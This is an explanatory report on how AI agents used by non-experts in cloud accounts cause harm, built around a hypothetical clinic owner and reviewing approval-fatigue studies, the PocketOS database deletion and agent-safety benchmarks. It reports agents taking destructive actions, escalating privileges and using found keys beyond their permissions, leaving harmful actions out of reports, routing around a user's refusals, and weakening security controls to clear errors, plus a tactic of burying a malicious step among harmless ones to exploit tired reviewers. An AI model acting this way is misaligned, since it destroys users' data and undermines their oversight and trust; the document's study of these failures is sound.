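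In the model, f was zero for actions in YOLO mode because no prompt appeared, and the 31 cases are failures of u. One of the team's examples shows how easily a prompt can become unreadable. A user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The approval prompt showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. The user chose "yes, and don't ask again" for the editing command. The edit was harmless, but the user had also approved later uses of that command.

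Short commands can be just as hard to judge. The line `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever is in setup.py, and the prompt doesn't show the file's contents. Even an expert would have to open the file to know what she was approving. A one-line command to deploy an app to the cloud can have the same problem, since it puts online whatever the project folder contains, including a key that the agent left there.

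The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Users filed 205 of the 290 as issues on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They developed their categories by hand from 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed the labels and refined the definitions.

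The 105 reports make up 36 percent of the collection, but the rate at which approval fails is unknown, because nobody files a report when a prompt works and there is no count of the prompts users answered over those two years. In the whole collection, only 158 reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it had any effect. The collection can still show how approval goes wrong. People who file issues on GitHub are mostly developers, but a non-expert is at least as exposed to an unreadable prompt as a developer.

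### Prompts that the user stops reading

People scrutinise prompts less as they answer more of them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent given in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the actions are routine and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. More tellingly, Anthropic also reports that by June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

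Anthropic also tested attention by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused to approve it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

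Every tester saw the dangerous command, so f was 1 and the refusal rate estimates a × u. If the testers understood commands equally well throughout, the drop from 17 to 5 percent means their attention fell by about 70 percent. But fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because fresh testers still approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Most of them either weren't reading from the start or read the command without recognising the danger, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

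There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic published them to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. It calls the testers professionals but doesn't describe their skills. They worked in a test environment where mistakes wouldn't harm them, and people may take more care with their own files. Willison, who is often critical of such claims, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe.

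Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the team thinks is probably an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another, with three hours to deliver something, said they would read nothing and test the result later.

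The team recruited survey participants through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so the sample isn't representative, and people tend to overrate their own diligence. About three quarters of the practitioners surveyed said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Some interviewees won't let an agent touch production systems or cloud environments at all.

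These habits depend on knowing what to expect. A developer notices when an agent that should be fixing a web page asks for access to billing. The clinic owner can't tell which requests are unusual, because every prompt seems strange at first and they all seem familiar by the twentieth.

Refusing a request can also fail, because the agent may look for another way to do the task. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. After a while, Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents normally look for another route after a refusal, and that this is often useful. But the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limit they had tried to set. If the clinic owner refused the Editor role, the agent might propose a narrower role, or it might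 make the bucket writable by anyone, which would also fix the uploads.

### When more prompts make the user less safe

If prompts tire people out, adding more may let more bad changes through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, a guard program gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. If the threshold is too high, dangerous actions can go ahead without review, but if it is too low, the reviewer gets so many requests that she starts approving everything.

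Turan assumed that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, her capacity. With each further review, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 percent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60 percent chance at her 45th review and a 20 percent chance from her 65th onward.

The experiment tested this reviewer on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Turan weighted the set towards hard cases and personally labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Simple rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest.

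| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending the reviewer everything is less safe than sending her about two thirds. When Turan ignored fatigue and considered only the harm from the guard's mistakes, the best policy was to send her almost everything.

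The experiment used an equation in place of a human reviewer, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The guard was also weak, which is why so many dangerous actions get through even at the best setting. Turan also found that three AI personas, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, agreed only moderately when labeling which actions were risky. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Language models playing roles are a poor substitute for people, but anyone designing approval prompts for a cloud account would also have to decide what is risky enough to ask about.

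Turan's reviewer also makes no mistakes while she is fresh, but a non-expert does. If a non-expert has a capacity of 50 but recognises only one bad change in ten, as in the illustration above, she would catch about 8 percent of dangerous actions at the best setting and 6 percent if she reviewed everything. Fewer prompts would save her time without making her account noticeably safer.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones, as in Turan's simulation. With a reviewer whose capacity is 25 and a guard that sends her 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. If the guard sends her only 26 percent of routine actions, the attack doesn't start to work until there are about 100 harmless actions. The writer of a poisoned setup guide could do the same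 by making the guide long and tedious and putting the harmful step near the end.

### What experience changes

Experienced users approve fewer steps than beginners. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study of how people used Claude Code, says that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, at about 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for beginners.

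Experienced users may have switched to a better kind of supervision, in which they watch the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong instead of answering every prompt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of practitioners said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52.3 percent said they check the result at the end. The figures could also mean that experienced users give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible reasons for the growth in autonomy.

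A clinic owner who uses an agent every week would probably learn to trust it. She may not learn when to interrupt it, because that takes some knowledge of cloud services, and approving the agent's changes teaches her little about them. The agent also rarely tells her afterwards that she should have refused a change.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents in several steps:

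1. The user has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while it produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them.
2. Under that load, she falls back on shortcuts. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree more readily if they see the suggestion before forming a view of their own.
3. Because she does less of the work herself, the skills she would need to judge it fade.
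4. Companies often train models on human feedback, so careless supervision may affect how later agents behave.

The paper argues for a position and contains no new data. Much of the evidence for fading skills comes from other uses of AI, including a study of people writing essays with a language model. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt more often, which doesn't fit well with a simple decline in skill, although they may not be interrupting at the right moments.

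The clinic owner has no cloud skills to lose, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI while learning a new task may never develop the basic skills to judge it. They also note that experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer works in an unfamiliar programming language. A clinician used to making careful decisions about patients could make the same mistake in a cloud console.

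Their remedies include pausing the agent's work, teaching people to recognise fatigue, and rotating reviewers to keep them alert. A hospital could rotate its reviewers, but the clinic cannot, because its owner is the only reviewer.

### What approval can still stop

Approval works better when people know what the action means. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest experiment to the clinic owner's situation. It analysed results from 113 American adults, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved.

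One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. Their answers varied a lot with the action.

| Unrequested action | Participants who allowed it, out of 34 |
| --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
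| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since many people would welcome a call to the airport. But most participants stopped a public post, an unwanted purchase and a permanent deletion, and an agent without prompts would have carried out all three. The best argument for approval is that a person who isn't an engineer can protect herself from an obviously unwanted action if the prompt states the action in words she understands.

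Participants had several advantages over someone supervising a real agent. The session lasted about 11 minutes and contained only 18 actions, too few to cause much fatigue. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. Bad actions are rarer in ordinary use, and a user who has approved 50 harmless ones has less reason to examine the next.

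A second group of 44 people had an AI model approve the safe-looking actions for them. Each person answered 10 prompts instead of 18, and the 10 included all seven unrequested actions. They blocked 53.9 percent of those actions, no better than the people who answered every prompt, though fewer prompts might help in a longer session.

The remaining 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the prompts came, they approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that approved every step. After statistical adjustment, Yan found that the rules group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. The approval rates aren't perfectly comparable,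 because participants with rules saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask". Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment. Still, letting non-experts set rules did not make them stricter.

None of these studies tested non-experts on cloud changes. Yan's participants had no software jobs, but they judged everyday actions. Zhong, Salerno and their colleagues studied coding agents and the people who use them. The low value of u in the illustration is therefore an assumption, and testing people like the clinic owner on real cloud prompts could show that it is too low or too high.

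Cloud prompts may be harder to judge than Yan's, even in plain language, because a role permits things that may happen later, while a lounge pass is a single purchase whose full cost the prompt can state. A plain description of the Editor role would have to state that the booking app, or anyone who takes it over, could spend the clinic owner's money, delete her data and change most of the project at any time from then on. She could judge that description, and would probably ask why a photo upload needs so much power, but the command in the prompt contains only the role's name.

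Users do push back more when the question concerns their goals. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The clinic owner could correct a plan that let all staff see photos meant only for the doctor. But Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. If the plan says "give the app access to storage," the agent could grant either a role limited to one bucket or the Editor role, and the clinic owner's approval would cover both.

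## When the agent deletes or changes things nobody asked for

An approval covers only what the agent proposes, but an agent can also make a change that wasn't in any plan or prompt. This can happen without an attacker. In the best-documented case, the agent was trying to get past an error during routine work.

Suppose the clinic owner keeps two copies of her booking app, the live one that patients use and a test copy for trying out changes. She asks the agent to add appointment reminders to the test copy. Four ordinary steps could cost her the live database:

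1. The agent meets an error. The database rejects the test copy's password.
2. It guesses the cause. It decides that the test database is broken and that a fresh one would help, although somebody may simply have changed the password.
3. It looks for permission. Its own login can't delete databases, but it finds a key in the project folder that can.
4. It deletes the database without checking which copy of the app depends on it. Both copies do.

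Engineers troubleshoot much the same way, and it usually works. But a careful engineer would ask at step 3 whether the login lacked that permission for a reason, and at step 4 would check what else used the database. Either check would have saved the clinic's data.

### How an error sets it off

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents simple jobs and made something go wrong in each, such as a missing file or a web page that no longer existed. They use the term "accidental meltdown" for cases where an agent responds to an ordinary error with unsafe behaviour and nobody is attacking it. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 contained at least one behaviour that the team rated medium or high in severity. Agents searched through unrelated files, emailed strangers and worked around access limits. The team also graded 406 successful runs of the same jobs without an error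 and found only three unsafe behaviours, one of them above low severity.

Two of the seven scenarios come close to step 3. The user asked for the contents of a file that the agent had no permission to read, on a computer where the agent could take administrator powers without a password. In 144 runs with GPT-5, the team recorded 66 cases of an agent raising its own privileges and 13 of an agent changing access controls, a count that can include failed attempts. Some people who ask for a protected file would want the agent to use those powers, so the figures depend on which actions the team counted as unacceptable. One agent's behaviour is harder to defend. After being refused access to a file, it searched the computer until it found a log showing that it had administrator powers. It used them to print out a large number of settings, which included the file's secret and the team's own OpenAI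 key.

More thinking time didn't reduce the problem, and several of the behaviours became more common as OpenAI's models became more capable. In a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, an agent correctly worked out that something was blocking its network access and stopped. But a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal made it continue, and it found a way around the block.

The team gave most of the agents full access to the machine. The tasks involved files and web pages, so applying the results to a cloud account is an inference, though an agent meets the same kind of refusals there.

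### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder posted an account on X on April 25, 2026, the day after an agent deleted the company's live database. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, events ran as follows:

1. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing changes.
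2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
3. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.
4. It went looking for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. He didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
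5. The agent sent Railway a single command with the volume's ID. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.
6. The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, which were his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

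On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes, counting from when the two of them got in touch. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

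A Railway employee, Abdelwahab, gave the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent had used an older route through the programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it restored the data even though the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

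Railway's documentation already described the difference between the two routes. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13, and an employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. PocketOS therefore got back data that customers had no reason, based on Railway's documentation, to expect to recover.

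Railway has since extended soft delete, which lets users undo a deletion for a set period, to its programming interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says an "overeager agent" can no longer wipe out data with one request. However, the method for restoring a volume is easy to miss. In the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried to rescue a deleted volume by reattaching it, and Railway's support bot explained that he should have used a restoration link that Railway emails to the account's administrators. A non-expert whose agent deletes a volume has two days to find that email, and she may not know anything is missing.

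### What remains disputed

The accounts differ on what the agent was told to do. Crane describes a routine staging task, and Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. Both could be partly right, since the agent started in staging and then picked up a token that gave it access to everything. Crane's post doesn't quote the instruction or include the full session log, so outsiders can't tell whether the wording encouraged a drastic fix.

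Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token can do everything and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

Crane and Abdelwahab are partly talking about different limits. Crane wanted tokens restricted by operation, so that one made for web addresses could not delete anything. Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens that are restricted by where they work. A token of that kind for managing the live service's web addresses would have had to work on the live service, so it might still have been able to delete the live volume.

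Crane said in his first post that three months of bookings were gone. He and Cooper both later said that Railway had restored the data, though many retellings leave this out. Abdelwahab says Railway restored all of it. Nobody outside the two companies seems to have checked. But Crane had already contacted lawyers and was publicly furious with Railway, so he had little reason to exaggerate how well the recovery went.

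### Why the agent's confession proves little

Crane later asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent quoted a rule against guessing, admitted it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* recommends treating the details with caution because some of them come from the chatbot.

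The Verge is right to be wary. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by continuing the text it has been given. In this case that was presumably the record of the session, followed by a question about why it had deleted the database. Such a record contains the commands the agent ran and any reasoning it wrote down at the time. It doesn't show what made the model choose deletion over another fix, so the model has to supply a plausible reason.

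Parts of the confession can be checked against the session log, which would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation first. But no log can confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging. It may have, but the model could have written the same sentence without ever considering whether the deletion would reach beyond staging.

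The agent also seems to overstate its guilt in the confession. The rule it quotes at length forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The agent went against the purpose of that rule, but deleting a cloud storage volume at Railway isn't a git command, so a reader who believes the confession would wrongly conclude that a clear ban on the deletion had failed.

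Crane got the agent to describe what it had done wrong because he already knew that the database was gone. Agents often leave such actions out of their reports. Jha and colleagues found that 41 percent of the medium- and high-severity behaviours that agents successfully carried out were missing from the final message to the user. In one run, an agent looking for a data file received an ordinary web page instead, treated the page's code as the data and reported meaningless findings as a success. Someone who can't read commands depends on these messages more than a developer does. If something goes wrong in the clinic's account, the owner would do better to save the session and get the provider's activity log to someone who can read it than to ask the agent for an explanation.

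### Who the users were

Agents were deleting live databases before PocketOS. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, posted that an agent from Replit, a platform for building apps by describing them, had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The models have changed since then, but the PocketOS case was similar in that an instruction to leave things alone didn't stop the agent.

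Jha and colleagues cite several such stories, including Lemkin's post and a February 2026 Business Insider article about Meta's director of AI alignment, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She had to run to her computer because OpenClaw was deleting her email.

None of these people is much like the clinic owner. The Meta director is a specialist. Crane runs a software company, kept a separate staging environment, had written rules for the agent and was paying for what he considered the best model available. Lemkin is probably the closest to a non-expert, but he has spent years around software companies. It's therefore an inference that people with less knowledge run a greater risk, and they may be safer in one respect. The agent at PocketOS found a powerful token because the company had stored one, and a clinic that has never used the command line may not have one stored.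 But an agent already working in the owner's signed-in browser doesn't need to find a token.

Hosting companies are seeing more customers like her. Abdelwahab writes that many people now come to Railway through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than the platform was designed for.

### Blind goal-directedness

In PocketOS's case, the agent chose a destructive step on its own. Agents can also fail by carrying out a request that any attentive person would question. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) call this blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

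The team wrote 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, 30 for each of three patterns. Another language model read a record of each attempt and judged whether the agent showed an intention to do the undesirable thing and whether it fully carried that out. The table gives averages across nine models.

| Pattern | Example | Showed the intention | Carried it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
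| Ignoring context | Posting a file's contents as a comment when the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when the request is ambiguous | Running one of two scripts without opening either, which deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | "Protecting" confidential files by letting everyone read and change them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

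The university's press release, *Blind Ambition* (Danelski, 2026), says that agents took undesirable actions 80 percent of the time and caused damage 41 percent of the time, but in the paper the 80 percent refers to intentions. Neither figure estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the team used trial runs to refine the tasks until they reliably drew out the behaviour. The judging model agreed with human reviewers about 94 percent of the time, but the team checked this on only 48 attempts, all by GPT-4.1.

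In some of the records, the model warned that an action was unsafe and then took it anyway. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked to open a folder's permissions to everyone, wrote that this was insecure and suggested a safer setting, then typed the insecure command. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had asked for it. If what a model writes just before acting can fail to match what it does, an explanation written afterwards, like the PocketOS confession, deserves even less trust.

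Shayegani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 showed the intention in 63.3 percent of tasks, but in 21.1 percent when it had a standing instruction to pause and reflect before each step. A non-expert could paste in an instruction like that without understanding cloud settings.

### How newer models do

The models in that study are at least a year old, and no later scores on the same 90 tasks appear to be public. The closest recent test is *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which has 600 tasks in which the danger only becomes visible when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei. The agent can read on one page that the session is in a 40-degree hot tub, and on another that Mei is pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 degrees. The PocketOS deletion may have had the same structure, if one record listed the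 volume to delete and another showed that the live service was using it.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the harmful booking in at most 3.6 percent of runs. Other general-purpose models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, did so in 17.5 to 91.6 percent. This test differs from Shayegani's, so the numbers don't measure progress directly, but the best current models seem far more careful.

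Part of that caution comes from doing less. Zhou and colleagues also ran a harmless version of every task, and in three of the five configurations of the Claude and GPT models, the agent finished only 24.2 to 65.5 percent of them. Claude Opus 5 stopped on roughly a quarter to a third of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, set to think hard, had an almost perfect safety score mainly because it kept looping until it ran out of steps. Only GPT-6.1 Sol on a low setting was both safe and useful, finishing 83.6 percent of the harmless tasks with a harm rate of 3.6 percent. An agent that stops too often is also a problem for the clinic owner, because each time she has to decide whether to tell it to carry on.

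When the user stated the danger in one sentence of the instructions, harmful bookings by the riskier, general-purpose models fell to between 1.1 and 22 percent. The same sentence was much less effective when the agent read it on a screen. So it may help to tell an agent directly that patients are using the live database and that the agent must not touch it, even if the console already shows this. The clinic owner could write that warning, but she would have trouble warning the agent about a danger she has never heard of.

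Slightly older models look less safe in tests designed to provoke failures. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, on two sets of 30 starting scenarios, chosen because they had produced the most severe results with a smaller Claude model. Opus 4.6 misbehaved in 80 percent of the scenarios in one set and 70 percent in the other, according to a preliminary human check. The rate for everyday requests would be far lower, since these scenarios were picked as worst cases.

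*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examines why Claude's 4.5 models failed on some of its 300 tasks. Sometimes the agent saw harmful content but didn't recognise that it should refuse, and sometimes it ran a script without opening it. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to inspect a suspicious standalone file, but not a script inside a tidy, professional-looking project. Most cloud work looks tidy and professional, so an agent that relies on appearances could easily run scripts there without inspecting them.

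### Tests on cloud administration

Few tests use a real cloud provider's account. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests how well agents run computer infrastructure, notes that an earlier test left out cloud interfaces because they are hard to include. Another test, SREGym, has agents deal with realistic failures, but its published instructions are for servers that the testers manage themselves. *InfraBench* includes settings specific to cloud providers and monitors side effects. Its reviewers flagged 27 actions in 16 logged trials, such as destructive changes to files and bypassing safety or privilege limits. The logs and the review were incomplete, so these numbers can't be used to rank agents or estimate a failure rate.

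*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests what agents do when an instruction for operating live systems leaves something out. The clinic owner's requests would nearly always leave something out, because she doesn't know which details matter. A developer who writes "clean up the old test database" at least knows there are several databases and could name one if the agent asked.

Neither test has non-experts give the instructions. In a useful experiment, people like the clinic owner would describe what they want in their own words to an agent whose account holds a live and a test copy of the same app. Researchers would then count how often the agent changes the live copy.

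### What incident collections can show

Until someone runs that experiment, most of the evidence on cloud deletions comes from incidents. One detailed case, PocketOS, is enough to show that a capable model working for a software company with written rules can delete a live database in one step, and to show which conditions made this possible. Railway could fix several of those conditions within days.

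It can't show how often agents delete or change things nobody asked for. As with the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, there appears to be no public count of total tasks to compare the failures with.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. A dramatic case spreads widely. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and a reader who sees the same deletion in news reports, a university press release and a research paper's references can mistake it for several incidents. Less dramatic cases may never be reported. If an agent deletes a file without mentioning it, the owner may not find out for months, and a non-expert who does notice may assume it was her own mistake.

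Collections also preserve early mistakes. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. That matches what Crane believed on Saturday, but by Sunday he was saying he had his data back.

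## Settings that work but leave data open

A misconfiguration is a setting that lets a service run but exposes data, access or money in a way the owner did not intend. If a setting lets strangers read a database, for example, the app keeps working, so the owner sees no outage. By contrast, when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, people waiting to collect rental cars noticed the next morning.

When an access rule is too strict, part of the app usually fails, the user complains and the agent tries again. A rule that is too loose usually causes no error, so an agent that judges success by whether the app works will leave it in place.

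Trial and error therefore removes the strict mistakes and keeps the loose ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each attempt at a rule has a 40 percent chance of being right, a 30 percent chance of being too strict and a 30 percent chance of being too loose. The agent retries after every strict attempt, with the same odds, so it never finishes with a strict rule:

share of finished rules that are too loose = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4) = about 43%

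A real agent could do worse than this, because the obvious response to a "permission denied" message is to loosen something.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found this pattern in 100 of 1,186 vulnerabilities in web apps that AI agents had built. In these "function-fix side effects", the agent cleared a visible error by weakening or bypassing a security control. In one app, the agent got past a login error by adding a second login with a fixed username and password. The researchers rated 77 of the 100 as high or critical in severity.

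Another 13 vulnerabilities came from the agent inventing a technical detail, such as an encryption function that doesn't exist. Most invented details break the app, so somebody fixes them. The 13 that the team found had caused no obvious error.

### The clinic's photo bucket

Suppose the clinic owner refuses to give her booking app the Editor role, so the agent looks for another way to fix the failing photo uploads:

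1. It reads the error, which states that the bucket denied access to the app.
2. It gives "allUsers", Google's name for everyone on the internet, permission to read and write files in the bucket. Unless one of Google's safeguards blocks the change, it takes effect within minutes.
3. It uploads a test photo, which now appears in the app.
4. It tells the owner that uploads work, which is true.

From then on, anyone with a photo's address can open the photo without logging in. A patient might forward the address, or it might stay in the browser history of a shared computer. Depending on the role the agent chose, a stranger may also be able to list every file in the bucket or replace the photos.

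The agent could also have fixed the uploads with a narrower rule, giving the same permission only to the app's service account and only for this bucket. The app would then check which patient had logged in before fetching a photo. The agent's upload test passes under both rules because it never includes a visitor who should be denied access.

The owner can run that missing test herself. She uploads a harmless picture as a test patient, copies the picture's address and opens it in a private browser window, where she isn't logged in. If the picture appears, the bucket may be public, although some apps deliberately use links that give temporary access without a login. To be sure, she can check the public access column in the Google console's list of buckets, where "Public to internet" means the bucket is open.

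She should also log in as a second test patient and try the address of the first test patient's photo, because the app can still show patients each other's photos even when the bucket is closed to strangers.

### Four other settings with the same problem

Other cloud settings can also fail without any obvious sign. One is row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which records each user may read or change.

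| Setting | Safe version | Unsafe version | What the owner sees | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage bucket | Only the app can reach the files | Everyone on the internet can | Photos upload and load | Open photos, and sometimes list or replace them |
| Database | Each patient can read only their own records | No row-level security | Each patient's page shows the right bookings | Read every patient's records, and sometimes change them |
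| Server port | Only known addresses can reach the administrators' entrance | Every address can | She can connect from home and from work | Reach the login page and try to get in |
| Role | The app can do only what its task needs | The app can change most of the project | Every feature works | Take over the app, then use everything the role allows |
| API key | The key works for one service | The key works for every service in the project | The map loads | Use the other services at her expense |

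The unrestricted key in the last row is the setting that cost Lúcio's family tyre shop thousands of dollars.

A port is a numbered entrance to a server. Visitors to a website use one port, while administrators use others to control the machine. If an agent can't connect to a server it has just created, opening an administrators' port to every address often fixes this. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. According to O'Reilly, a misconfigured page could reveal every credential that the agent used.

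Attackers look for such openings on a large scale. Krebs on Security also describes an attacker with apparently little skill who used commercial AI services to find exposed management ports and weak passwords. The attacker broke into more than 600 security appliances in at least 55 countries within five weeks, but moved on when a system was better protected. Closing a port may therefore be enough to deter this kind of attacker.

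### A broad role from an official kit

The provider's own software can create an overly broad role. AWS offers a starter toolkit for AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. When a developer runs one launch command, the kit creates what the agent needs, including its role. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the default role.

The role covered resources across the whole AWS account, not just the new agent's. It let an agent read the stored conversations of every other AgentCore agent in the account, start those agents, and download the packaged software of unrelated programs. An attacker who took over one minor agent could compromise the others. Unit 42 named this problem "Agent God Mode". The team demonstrated the attack in its own test setup and doesn't report that criminals have used it.

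Unit 42 told AWS about the problem in November 2025. AWS then updated its documentation to warn that the default roles are "designed for development and testing purposes" and that it doesn't recommend them for production. In a statement to the researchers, AWS wrote that the roles "should never be used in a production system".

The warning helps a developer who reads the documentation before launching. The kit is for developers, so its effect on non-experts is an inference. But a clinic owner who wants a chatbot might have an agent run the launch command for her. She would see a working chatbot and never open the page with the warning. The agent might read the warning, but to follow it, the agent would have to write a narrower role, which could cause new errors, while the default role works immediately.

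### Databases without row-level security

Many AI-built apps keep their data in Supabase, a hosted database service. The app's page runs in the visitor's browser and contacts the database directly, using a key that Supabase intends to be public, so row-level security must keep visitors from reaching other people's records. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* gives a typical rule that lets a user read a record only if the user ID in it matches their own.

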